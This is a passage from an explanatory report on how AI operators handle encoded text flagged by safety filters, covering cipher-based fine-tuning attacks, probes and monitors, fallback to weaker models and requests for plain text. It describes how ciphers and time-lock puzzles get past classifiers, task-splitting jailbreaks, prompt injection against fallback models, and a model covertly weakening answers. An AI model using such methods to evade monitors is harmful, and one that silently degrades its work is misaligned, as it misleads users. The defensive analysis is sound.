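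*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* supports using a stronger reviewer. The researchers' probes did little better than guessing on the five unfamiliar ciphers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to read those ciphers and applied the same probe without retraining. It now ranked a harmful text above a harmless one up to 98.85% of the time, close to the 99.90% it reached on plain text. The probe had failed on the ciphers because the model couldn't read them.

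This result is encouraging, but the model learned the ciphers through fine-tuning. The experiment doesn't cover ciphers that a user explains in the conversation, or ones that the model only half understands. A model might recover enough of a message to give useful help while its activations gave the probe an unclear signal.

Companies that let customers fine-tune copies of their models face a separate risk, because a customer can teach a copy a cipher with harmless examples and then add harmful material in that cipher. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for defenses against this in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B on ordinary datasets and on seven ciphers, two of which hide a message in lines of harmless-looking verse. They then trained a probe on activations from ordinary copies and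 from copies trained on four of the ciphers. The other three ciphers were new to the probe, and one of them belonged to a family it hadn't been trained on.

The researchers compared the probe with OpenAI's moderation service, the fine-tuned model judging its own input, and a Claude model prompted to watch for ciphers.

| Monitor | Share of harmful enciphered prompts detected, lowest to highest cipher |
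|---|---|
| Probe | 96.8% to 100% |
| Fine-tuned model judging its own input | 87.4% to 99.9% |
| Claude, prompted to watch for ciphers | 45.8% to 100% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% to 0.2% |

Claude caught everything except in the two verse ciphers, where it caught 46% and 81%. These ciphers read like ordinary English, so a characters-per-token filter would probably miss them too.

But every enciphered prompt in this comparison was harmful. Claude and the self-judging model had instructions to reject encrypted messages, so both could score well by recognizing a cipher without reading it. The probe may have learned the same shortcut. It gave very few false alarms on the ordinary fine-tuned models, but those didn't involve ciphers. When Youstra and colleagues trained it on plain text alone, it did poorly on new ciphers, and adding one family of ciphers to the training improved it sharply.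 The probe in the later experiment with Llama 3.1 needed no such retraining. The two studies used different models, data and probe designs, so it is unclear why their results differed.

Zhang and colleagues encountered a related problem. In their first analysis, a probe appeared to find harmful content in Llama Guard's activations for 77 of 100 harmful prompts in a Caesar cipher, although the classifier had blocked none of them. The model underlying Llama Guard couldn't decode that cipher, so the researchers concluded that the probe was responding to surface features of the text. Before relying on a probe to review encoded text, an operator should test it on harmless and harmful messages in the same cipher. Usually only the company that runs the model can do this, because a business that rents the model has no access to its activations.

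A slower reviewer for fine-tuning can question the model directly. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a language model agent that receives both the customer's training data and the fine-tuned model. The agent uses the data to design questions that might bring out harmful behavior, and it can detect attacks that use hidden ciphers. Its cost still limits its use, and an attacker could plant text in the training data to mislead it. This kind of review suits fine-tuning better than chat because customers can wait much longer for a training run than for a reply.

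### Human review

A person can often recognize an innocent explanation that a classifier misses, such as an access key in a configuration file or an exercise from a cryptography course. People can't read all the traffic, so an operator has to choose which cases to send them. One common approach is to send those where the automated reviewer is least confident.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured how much this could help. Six open language models decided whether to flag about 200 items from each of seven public safety benchmarks. Roughly half the items were harmful. On average, the models were wrong on 26% of the items. Setting aside the half on which each model was least confident lowered the error rate on the remaining items to 15%. Setting aside a random half would have left it at about 26%.

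The benefit depended on the model. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, while OLMo-2-7B's fell only from 32% to 25%, because OLMo's confidence poorly predicted whether it was right. The models were also overconfident, averaging 94% confidence but 74% accuracy. An operator who sent human reviewers only the cases below, say, 90% confidence would leave many mistakes among the cases handled automatically.

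The study had no human reviewers. It measured the errors that remained in the half handled automatically, and people would also make mistakes on the other half. The items were ordinary English, so the drop from 26% to 15% is weak evidence about ciphers. A classifier may label a message safe with high confidence even though it can't decode it, and then no person would see the message. For encoded text, a failed decoding attempt is a better reason to call in a human than low confidence.

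The amount of work is another obstacle to human review. On a service with a million exchanges a day, Anthropic's probe would escalate 5.5%, or 55,000, and reviewing them at one minute each would take more than 900 hours. The 0.05% that remain after the automated second stage would take about eight hours, which one person could manage. Human review is therefore practical only after an automated reviewer has filtered the exchanges, and even then a minute is rarely enough to work out an unfamiliar cipher. The user also has to wait, unless the operator releases the answer first and reviews it afterwards.

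People aren't necessarily better than software at reading encoded text. Youstra and colleagues studied ciphers partly because enciphered training data can get past human reviewers as well as content filters. A reviewer who reads a harmless poem has no particular reason to look for a second message in it. Human review also exposes private material, since the flagged text will include passwords, keys and customers' files.

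### When the reviewer cannot read it either

Some flagged text will remain unread after every available check, and *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographically hide a message so that nobody can recover it without a certain amount of computing time. A model that runs long enough can solve the puzzle and follow the instructions inside. If such puzzles exist, a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve them or even distinguish prompts that contain them from innocent ones.

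This result limits the low-compute first stage of a cascade more than the reviewer, because an operator can give the reviewer as much time as the guarded model has. But the reviewer receives only text that the first stage flags. The theorem concerns specially constructed prompts and a model able to solve them, so it gives no estimate of how often ordinary ciphers will defeat a reviewer.

When the reviewer can't read the text, the operator still has to choose a response and needs a default. A harm classifier returns a score whether or not it can interpret the message, so the operator has to add a separate outcome for text that the reviewer couldn't read, for instance by checking whether any decoding produced recognizable language. Suppose the reviewer decodes 900 of 1,000 flagged exchanges. The operator can treat those like any other plain text. For the remaining 100, it still has to refuse,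 use a weaker model, ask for plain text, or answer and watch the account. If the operator sets no default, the classifier's score determines the response, and with either of the two classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested, nearly all of the enciphered messages among the 100 would get an answer.

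## The case for answering with a weaker model

An operator who can't find out what a message asks for can still choose which model answers it. Sending flagged text to a less capable model limits the harm the answer can do to what that model is capable of, whatever the request contains and however the user disguised it. Refusal also works without knowing what the user asked, but it leaves an honest user with nothing. A weaker model still gives that user an answer, and for most everyday questions a somewhat older model answers well.

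The earlier calculation for choosing between refusing and answering extends to falling back to a weaker model. Suppose a refusal does 1 unit of harm to an honest user and a weaker answer does 0.2. A harmful answer does 10,000 units of harm if it comes from the strong model and 100 if it comes from the weaker one. As before, p is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. Fallback is better than answering normally when p × 9,900 > (1 − p) × 0.2, or when more than about one flagged exchange in 50,000 is harmful. It is better than refusing when p × 100 < (1 − p) × 0.8, or when fewer than about one in 126 is harmful. An operator who can't tell whether p is one in 500 or one in 20,000 should choose fallback, because it is the best option at both values.

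These numbers are invented, and the range depends heavily on the weaker model. If its harmful answers do 5,000 units of harm, fallback is the best choice only between about one in 25,000 and one in 6,250. Such a range exists only if two fractions add up to less than 1: the harm the weaker model can do divided by the harm the strong one can do, and the loss from a weaker answer divided by the loss from a refusal. Otherwise, either refusing or answering normally is always at least as good as fallback. The fractions add up to 0.21 in the first example and 0.7 in the second.

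### How fallback works on Claude Fable

The largest deployed example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced in June as the first model for general use from a new tier above the company's Opus models. Vetted partners could use the same model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5. Classifiers screened requests to Fable for dangerous subjects, and when one triggered, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal" and reported that the switch to Opus happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

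Because a false alarm only somewhat lowered the quality of the user's answer, Anthropic could make the classifiers very broad. At launch, almost every biology question went to Opus. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The company retrained the classifier in August, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

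The routing has also changed since launch. Anthropic describes the current arrangement in a help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers versions up to Fable 5.2, and in a developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*.

| Category | Typical trigger | Model that takes over from Fable |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Building exploits, malware or attack tools | Opus 4.8 |
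| Biology | Virology, toxicology, drug and molecular design | Opus 5 |
| Frontier language model development | Infrastructure for training large models, chip design | Opus 5 |
| Reasoning extraction | Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning | None |
| General harms | Other areas of the usage policy | None named |

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. In Anthropic's apps, Opus then answers the request in the same conversation. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback while the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case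 a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may also block the request.

Developers who use Anthropic's API have to opt in to fallback. Otherwise, their program receives a refusal, usually with the category that caused it. Those who opt in can let Anthropic choose the replacement based on the category, or name up to three models to try in order. The response identifies the model that answered and marks the point where one model took over from another. For about an hour, the service sends later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model, because the stronger one would probably decline them too. If the weaker model is overloaded, the developer still gets the refusal.

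Requests to extract the model's reasoning do not fall back to a weaker model. At launch, though, Anthropic sent suspected distillation, the use of a model's output to train a competing one, to Opus 4.8. In its guide, Anthropic now tells developers to change prompts that trigger the reasoning check.

### Encoded text has no category of its own

The published categories are mostly topics, such as cybersecurity and biology, and none is named for encoded text. A check on encoding could still exist, because the API allows refusals without a named category. Fable's classifiers also check for attempts to get around the safeguards, so a request for malware in a cipher might well trigger a fallback. But neither guide describes a rule that sends text to a weaker model just because it is encoded. The case for using fallback on obfuscation flags is therefore an inference from a system Anthropic built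 for a different purpose.

A system can rerun a request on a weaker model, tell the user and label the answer in the same way whatever caused the flag. The limits on the weaker model's ability also apply whether or not anyone reads the request.

Anthropic's way of choosing the weaker model is harder to apply to undecoded messages. Anthropic can send a question about malware to Opus 4.8 and one about toxins to Opus 5 because it knows the subject. An operator that doesn't know a message's subject needs a single model that is weak enough in every dangerous subject. That model will probably be less capable than the best replacement for any one subject, so honest users will get worse answers.

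The second set of safeguards may also fail. When Fable hands over a plain-text request about malware, Opus's classifiers can detect and block it. If the request is in a cipher and the first classifier couldn't identify its content, a similar classifier around the weaker model probably can't either. The operator then has to rely on the weaker model's limited ability and its own refusals.

Staying on the weaker model makes sense when a conversation is flagged for its topic, since a conversation about virology is likely to remain about virology. It makes less sense when a developer pastes in a configuration file with one access key and then spends an hour asking about page layout. An operator could return to the strong model once the flagged block is no longer in the conversation. But if the user has taught the model a cipher, later messages may use it, so it is reasonable to stay on the weaker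 model longer.

Checking everything the model reads would also cause more trouble with an obfuscation filter, because web pages and code repositories are full of encoded images, keys and hashes. An AI agent working through a large repository could end up on the weaker model for most of the job, even though nobody had disguised anything.

### The dispute over hidden limits

One of Fable 5's safeguards was originally hidden from users. According to the system card that Anthropic published with the model on June 9, 2026, Fable would still answer requests for help with developing frontier language models, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective. It might change the prompt, steer the model's internal activations or fine-tune a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The company has since replaced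 the passage, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) posted the original wording.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company restricted these requests because it didn't want to help other developers build equally risky systems that might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that a technical barrier would stop the developers most willing to break those terms.

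Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported for Fortune that researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models underhandedly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

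Some of these objections are to the restriction itself, but Lambert objected mostly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted the visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology as consistent and within Anthropic's rights, even though they could frustrate users, and asked why AI research didn't get the same treatment. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, similarly argues that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable, but that hiding the limits was a serious mistake.

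Anthropic backed down on June 10, announcing that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other categories. A spokesperson apologized, telling Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company revised the system card on June 11, and Opus 5 has since replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback. In a second post, Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but argued that Anthropic should drop the category altogether.

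### Visible and silent limits

Anthropic explained, in remarks Willison reproduced, that people can probe a visible safeguard. Someone who sees a notice after every block can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. The classifier then has to catch many variations on a dangerous request, which takes time to get right and leads to more false alarms. With a silent safeguard, the user doesn't know which wording worked, so the classifier can be narrower. Anthropic had chosen the silent version to release Fable quickly with very few false alarms, and its spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms as the company refined the visible version.

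This is a real advantage, especially in a field like AI training, where a subtly bad suggestion may be discovered only after a long and expensive experiment. But the same delay makes silent limits damaging to anyone who receives them by mistake. A researcher whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea was bad, the model made an ordinary error or Anthropic weakened the answer. A visible fallback gives them a reason to check the answer or ask elsewhere.

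The 0.03% figure understates the problem for the people most affected. If all the limited requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations had average traffic, Anthropic would have weakened its answers to about 30% of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because organizations that build AI models are likely to be heavy users. Still, a developer in that group would have had good reason to doubt any disappointing answer about training or chip design.

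Visible fallback doesn't remove all suspicion. In July, when Fable 5 returned after a suspension ordered by the US government, many users thought it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking group took only a day to establish that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. So outsiders might also have soon discovered a silent limit on a widely used model, even if Anthropic had left it out of the system card.

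There is less reason to hide a switch to a weaker model for encoded text than there was for AI research. Hiding it offers little protection, because an attacker can encode a difficult but harmless question, ask it again in plain text and compare the answers. Honest users would have more trouble detecting the switch, because models sometimes misread encoded text anyway. They couldn't tell from a wrong answer whether it came from a deliberate limit, a weaker model or an ordinary decoding error.

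Visible fallback to a separate, older model also makes the protection easier to measure, because the operator already knows from earlier tests what that model can do. If the operator instead weakens the strong model by steering it or changing its prompt, they have to test how much dangerous ability remains, and a new jailbreak might restore some of the lost ability.

### How much harm the weaker model can still do

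In Anthropic's own tests, the protection from falling back to a weaker model varies by task. The *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) compares the underlying model, Mythos 5.1, with Opus 5. In one test, the models tried to turn known crashes into working exploits in an old version of Firefox that ran without its full defenses. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%, so falling back to Opus 5 would have prevented a little less than half of the successful exploits.

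In another test, the models had to find and exploit flaws in open-source software without hints. Mythos 5.1 gained full control of a program's execution on 17 targets and Opus 5 on four. But both found some flaw in about 79% of trials, so fallback would have made almost no difference to someone who only needed to find a flaw. An operator can't assume that a weaker model is weaker at everything, and when it hasn't read the text, it doesn't know which ability the user needs.

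Anthropic sends cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, perhaps because Opus 5 is still so capable. The classifiers caught all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. Anthropic concluded that Fable gives no uplift on cyber tasks beyond Opus 4.8. To get the same protection for encoded text, an operator would need an obfuscation filter that reliably catches encoded requests.

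This comparison suggests a strong argument for fallback over refusal. If anyone can already use the weaker model directly, sending an attacker to it adds almost no harm, even if that model can do considerable harm. This holds only if the weaker model accepts encoded text when users approach it directly. An operator who refuses such text on every model would lose some protection by making an exception for fallback. The argument also takes the release of the weaker model as given. As models improve, a model that is dangerous today may become the fallback for a stronger one, so the operator has to keep checking whether the fallback is still weak enough.

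An older model may also be more willing to do harm. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's behavior, it found that fallback slightly worsened several scores because the replacement model was less well aligned, though the replacement was also less able to give significant help. Both tendencies would apply to encoded text, but the tests covered about 720 simulated scenarios on many subjects, and Anthropic did not report separate results for ciphers.

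Switching to a weaker model also limits ability less if the strong model has already written part of the answer. When a block interrupts a streaming answer, Anthropic gives the weaker model the text written so far and lets it continue. By then, the strong model may have worked out the difficult part. If the answer isn't streaming, the weaker model starts over without that text. An operator who fears that an encoded request is dangerous would do better to have the weaker model start over, even though this interrupts the user more.

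There is some evidence of attackers combining models. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into parts that looked harmless. They got a working exploit in four of those sessions, but only with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable, so it is unclear how much the strong model contributed. The testers wrote in plain language and chose the second model themselves.

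### Attacks on the user

Flagged text may also come from someone other than the user who wants to harm the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that an AI agent will read, such as an instruction to send private data to a stranger. An encoded block in a file could contain such instructions. If the operator responds to the flag by handing the task to an older model, that model may be easier to trick.

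The security company Gray Swan tested this on coding tasks, again without testing encoded text separately. Its automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic's cyber classifier often triggered, and Opus 4.8 took over.

| Attacker | Success rate overall | Share answered by Opus 4.8 | Successes against Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 9.26% | 95% | 0 of 369 requests |
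| Stronger version | 56.87% | about 64% | 0 of 2,826 requests |

Every successful attack was therefore against the weaker model. Part of the difference may come from which cases reached each model, since more aggressive attacks were probably more likely to trigger the classifier and be answered by Opus. On a separate benchmark of fixed attacks, the two models did about equally well, with one successful attack in 1,653 runs that fell back and four in 5,471 that didn't. In tests where the agent operated a computer through its screen, only two attacks succeeded, one of them against the fallback model.

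Anthropic can reduce the problem with additional probes that look for injected instructions. These probes cut the stronger attacker's overall success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, but it is unclear how well they would work on instructions in a cipher. An operator could also respond differently depending on where the text came from. If a user typed the encoded message, answering with a weaker model limits what the user can get. If the encoded block came from a web page and the agent can read private files or send messages, keeping the block away from the agent is safer than changing models.

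### Wrong answers that look right

A weaker model will probably be worse at decoding. If it can't decode the text at all, it can't carry out a harmful request in it, and it may tell an honest user that it couldn't read the text. Recovering most of a message and guessing the rest is a more serious problem.

For example, `dGltZW91dD0zMA==` is base64 for "timeout=30". If the model misreads the z as a 5, it gets "timeout=90". Both are plausible settings, so a developer who asked why a program was waiting too long might receive a confident explanation based on the wrong number. The user may not realize the model made a mistake, especially if they pasted in the block because they couldn't read it themselves.

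Anthropic's tests give some indirect evidence that older models make more such mistakes. In the behavioral tests for the September system card, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented the contents of files, tool results and earlier messages significantly less often than previous models. The models that take over from Fable belong to those earlier generations. The tests weren't about encoding, so they don't measure how often Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 misreads a cipher.

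A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that it presented calculated quantities with the same confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them. They could tell which only by redoing the calculations. If even the strong model does this, the operator has little reason to expect a weaker one to indicate reliably when it has guessed part of a message.

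These errors also hinder attackers, who may be unable to check a technical answer. But an attacker can try again with an encoding that the weaker model reads well, while an honest user who trusts the first answer has no reason to. The label naming the weaker model helps a little, since users can see from it that the answer came from a less capable system, but they can't see that the model may have misread the input.

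An operator can reduce the risk by asking the weaker model to write out the decoded message before it answers. Someone who has the original can then compare the two. If ordinary software can decode the text, the operator may not need a weaker model. The weaker model would then mostly handle text that software can't decode, which is the text it is most likely to get wrong.

This affects the calculation at the beginning of the section, which counted a weaker answer as one-fifth as bad as a refusal. That may be about right for a question about a recipe or a piece of code that the model can read. But if the model misreads a configuration file and the user acts on the answer, the mistake could easily do more harm than a refusal would have. If such mistakes are common enough that the average weaker answer is as bad for an honest user as a refusal, fallback is not the best choice at any level of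 precision, however harmless the weaker model is.

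## The case for asking for plain text

An operator who can't read a flagged message can also hold the request and reply, "This message contains encoded text that we can't check. Please send it again in plain words." An honest user who has the original can do this in a few seconds, but an attacker who complies has to get a harmful request past the ordinary content filter in plain words.

Economists call this screening. The party that knows less offers an option that is easy for one kind of person to accept and hard for another, and learns from who accepts it. For example, an insurer that sells a cheaper policy with a high deductible attracts mostly customers who expect few claims.

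As an invented example, suppose 10 of 1,000 flagged exchanges come from attackers and the rest from honest users. When the operator asks for plain text, 80% of the honest users send it, but only one of the ten attackers does. The 792 honest users who reply get their answers, whereas a refusal that didn't invite them to resend might have left many of them without one. Of the 207 people who don't reply, about 4% are attackers, up from 1% of the original group. Because the rest are honest, an operator shouldn't treat silence as an admission.

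A reply is also weak evidence about the sender, because an attacker can send something harmless and look like everyone else. However, the attacker would then get only a harmless answer.

Anthropic already gives blocked users similar advice. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page about filters for weapons of mass destruction, warns that base64 strings, hexadecimal sequences and git commit hashes (identifiers that version-control software gives to saved changes) can trigger a block. It advises users to leave such content out or explain in the surrounding text how and why they are using it. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* asks developers to consider whether they need the encoded content.

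Explaining encoded text is easier than translating it, and an explanation is the only option for a hash. But asking for an explanation is a poor way to screen out attackers, who can write "this is test data for my website" without revealing what the text says.

### Answering only the plain version

The operator doesn't have to trust the user's translation if it deletes the encoded block and gives the guarded model only the plain version. If a user encodes a request for malware and claims it was a request for a poem about autumn, the model will write the poem. The operator also has to remove the block from the conversation history, or the model could still read it and act on it.

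Sometimes plain text can't replace the encoded block. A programmer may want to know why two systems encode the same sentence differently, or an AI agent may have to pass the block unchanged to another program. In these cases, a false translation could get a harmful message past the filter, so the operator needs a way to check the translation.

### Checking a translation by encoding it again

Many encodings are deterministic, so the same text always produces the same result. If the operator knows which encoding the user applied, it can encode the user's plain version and compare the result with the flagged text.

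Suppose the flagged text is `RmVlZCB0aGUgY2F0` and the user translates it as "Feed the cat". Base64 works on three characters of ordinary English text at a time. A computer stores "cat" as the numbers 99, 97 and 116, or 24 binary digits:

01100011 01100001 01110100

Base64 divides the same digits into four groups of six:

011000 110110 000101 110100

These are the numbers 24, 54, 5 and 52, which stand for Y, 2, F and 0 in the base64 table. So "cat" becomes `Y2F0`, the last four characters of the flagged text. The other groups also match. If the user had claimed the message was "Feed the dog", the last group would have been different.

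| User's translation | The translation in base64 | Same as the flagged text? |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the cat | `RmVlZCB0aGUgY2F0` | Yes |
| Feed the dog | `RmVlZCB0aGUgZG9n` | No |

If the block is base64, the operator could have decoded it without the user's help. The check is more useful when software can't recover the original text. Nobody can recover a document from its hash, for example, but a user who has the document can supply it, and the operator can hash it and compare the results. A user can also name an unusual encoding that the operator's decoders would not have tried.

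An honest translation can fail the check over a tiny difference. If the user types "feed the cat" without the capital, the encoded text begins with `ZmVl` instead of `RmVl`. If the original came from a file that ended with a line break, the encoded text has an extra `Cg==` at the end.

Programs also write base64 in slightly different ways. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2025), a draft update of the standard, describes several. Some programs break the text into lines of 64 or 76 characters, some leave out the padding, and a version for web addresses replaces two of the symbols. An encoder can also fail to set the unused bits at the end to zero, so both `Zg==` and `Zh==` may decode to "f". The operator should convert both texts to a standard form before comparing them, and treat a mismatch as a reason to ask again.

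### When a match proves little

If the user enciphered the text with a secret key, the operator can't run the check without that key. It can ask for the key, but a dishonest user may be able to invent one that fits a harmless translation. For example, a cipher might move each letter of a message forward through the alphabet by the position of the corresponding key letter, counting A as zero. The ciphertext "MPL" then decrypts to "CAT" with the key "KPS" and to "DOG" with the key "JBF". When the key is as long as the message, some key fits every possible message of that length, so a match is no evidence that the translation is genuine.

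A match is much better evidence when there are few possible keys, as with the 25 shifts of a Caesar cipher. If the guarded model can read the message, it has probably seen the key earlier in the conversation. The operator should use that key and ignore any the user supplies afterwards.

Some encodings discard information, so several texts can match the same encoded message even when the encoding uses no key. On a telephone keypad, where 2 stands for A, B or C and 8 for T, U or V, the digits 228 could be "cat", "bat" or "act", and all three pass the check. A longer message has fewer sensible readings, but a user who wants to mislead the operator needs only one harmless alternative.

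Asking for plain text does not work against code words. If a block decodes to a sentence in which "food flavorings" stands for chemical reagents, the user can provide an accurate plain version that is as misleading as the encoded one.

### Asking the model to restate its answer

When the flagged text is the model's answer, the user may not know its content yet. The operator can instead hold the answer back, ask the guarded model to restate it in plain language, and run a content classifier on the restatement. The guarded model then writes up to twice as much text, and the user can't see the answer as the model produces it.

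The restatement may not match the original. The model may make mistakes with its own cipher, or summarize a long answer and leave out the one harmful line. Its safety training may lead it to tone down in plain text what it wrote freely in code. The user may also have told it earlier what to say if asked for a translation. The operator could ask in a new conversation that contains only the encoded answer, but then the model may not have the key.

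For a known encoding, the operator can encode the model's plain-text restatement and compare it with the original answer, as it would with a user's translation. It is safer to discard the encoded answer and send the user the restatement once the classifier has approved it, so that any harmful line the model left out of the restatement never reaches the user. If the user needs the encoded form, such as a greeting in a Caesar cipher for a treasure hunt, ordinary software can encode the approved text. Code words remain a problem because the model may carry them over into the restatement.

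### How users react to refusals and questions

No published experiment appears to have tested asking for plain text after a message is flagged as obfuscated. The closest evidence comes from studies of refusals made for other reasons and of clarifying questions about ordinary tasks.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to imagine having a harmless or a malicious reason for asking a neutral-sounding question, such as how to make fire without matches. Each participant rated eight prepared answers on seven-point scales. The table gives the average change compared with a full answer.

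| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 |
| Partial answer | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 |

Giving a reason made refusals seem much more transparent, but people still disliked them. Partial answers did best by a wide margin. An operator can't partly answer a message that is entirely encoded, but often only one block in a readable prompt is encoded. The model can then answer the rest and ask for that block in plain text. The partial answers in the experiment were deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was missing, so users might like an open request for the missing part more or less than they liked those answers.

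Explanations may also lose their effect when users see them often. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each. For most participants, the AI declined to answer either two or four of the questions. When it declined two, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it declined four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The AI cited missing or conflicting information, which participants could do nothing about. A request for plain text at least offers a way forward, but a developer who gets one every few messages will probably stop finding it reasonable.

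People seem to mind questions less than refusals. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or renting an apartment. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Those participants were slightly more satisfied, at 5.3 against 4.9 out of seven, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), both users and professionals interviewed about mental health support wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing or, as one user put it, to "ask what somebody means".

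But the questions in the earbud experiment also made people less careful. They spent 55 seconds reviewing each answer instead of 81, and accepted 52% of the answers that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39% in the group that got no questions. Someone who has just translated a block for the model may likewise assume the model understood everything else.

Some users will leave before they read the invitation. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used real conversation logs to compare nearly identical risky prompts that the same model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. A refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of 13 combinations of model and user group, and had no clear effect in the other six. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the original request. Operators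 who invite users to try again should therefore expect some to repeat the refused request.

It also matters whether the filter or the model decides when to ask. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models different standing instructions and measured how well their refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. When told to ask if the user's intent was unclear, the models scored 2.28 on a standard measure of discrimination, slightly below the 2.46 they scored when told to answer directly. Nobody answered the models' questions, so the results don't reflect the information a reply would add. For encoded text, the operator can have the flag trigger the request for plain text, so the model doesn't have to judge intent. Gupta and Tanwisuth also point out that standard safety tests often count a clarifying question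 as a refusal, so an operator relying on those tests couldn't tell the two apart.

### When nobody can supply the plain text

An unattended agent has no user to ask, but its developer could program it to respond to a request for plain text with the original of an encoded field, if it has one. If the agent's own model writes the translation, the operator learns nothing about the user. The operator also learns nothing about the user when the encoded text comes from a web page or a stranger's e-mail, because the person asked didn't write the text and may be its intended victim.

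Access keys and hashes have no plain-text version, but the model rarely needs the exact characters. A developer can replace the key in a configuration file with "MY_KEY", which also keeps the key private. This doesn't work for a genetic sequence or an unsolved puzzle, because the user is asking about the characters themselves.

Asking for plain text is harder to justify when the material is confidential. Josefsson warns that base64 hides passwords from view without protecting them, and that people who didn't know this have revealed passwords by sharing records of a network connection, perhaps to illustrate some other problem. Asking such a user for plain text could prompt them to type the password out, where any reviewer or colleague who sees the conversation can read it. If the text is properly encrypted, a plain-text version would give the provider information it couldn't otherwise have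 obtained. An employee may have no right to share that information, and may not reply for that reason. The request should therefore tell users to leave out passwords and private details.

Many people paste in encoded text because they want to know what it is. Someone who finds a long encoded command in a suspicious e-mail has a good reason to ask an AI model about it, and can't supply the plain text. If the operator insists on it, they may paste the command into an unknown decoding website or run it to see what it does. The operator would do better to let people answer "I don't know what this says" and send those cases to a reviewer.

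## The case for letting the text through and watching the account

An operator can let the guarded model answer as usual, record the flag and monitor the account's later activity. The other four responses interrupt, delay or weaken an answer because of one message that nobody has read.

An operator can learn little from one unreadable message, but much more from several sent by the same account. Storing flagged text also gives the operator more chances to decode it. The user may reveal the key later, an investigation of another account may turn up the same cipher, or the operator may acquire a better decoder. And an attacker who is never blocked doesn't get that feedback to refine the disguise. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank analysis, explains that the newest jailbreak methods use such feedback.

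Ordinary content checks keep running while the account is watched, so most of the added risk comes from answers that are also encoded or that look harmful only when read with the question.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains a similar argument about biological and chemical weapons. Like Sharma and colleagues, OpenAI expects an attacker to need help with many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of defense. But OpenAI relies on refusals, blocks and bans together, and doesn't use monitoring as a substitute for blocking.

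### How flags add up

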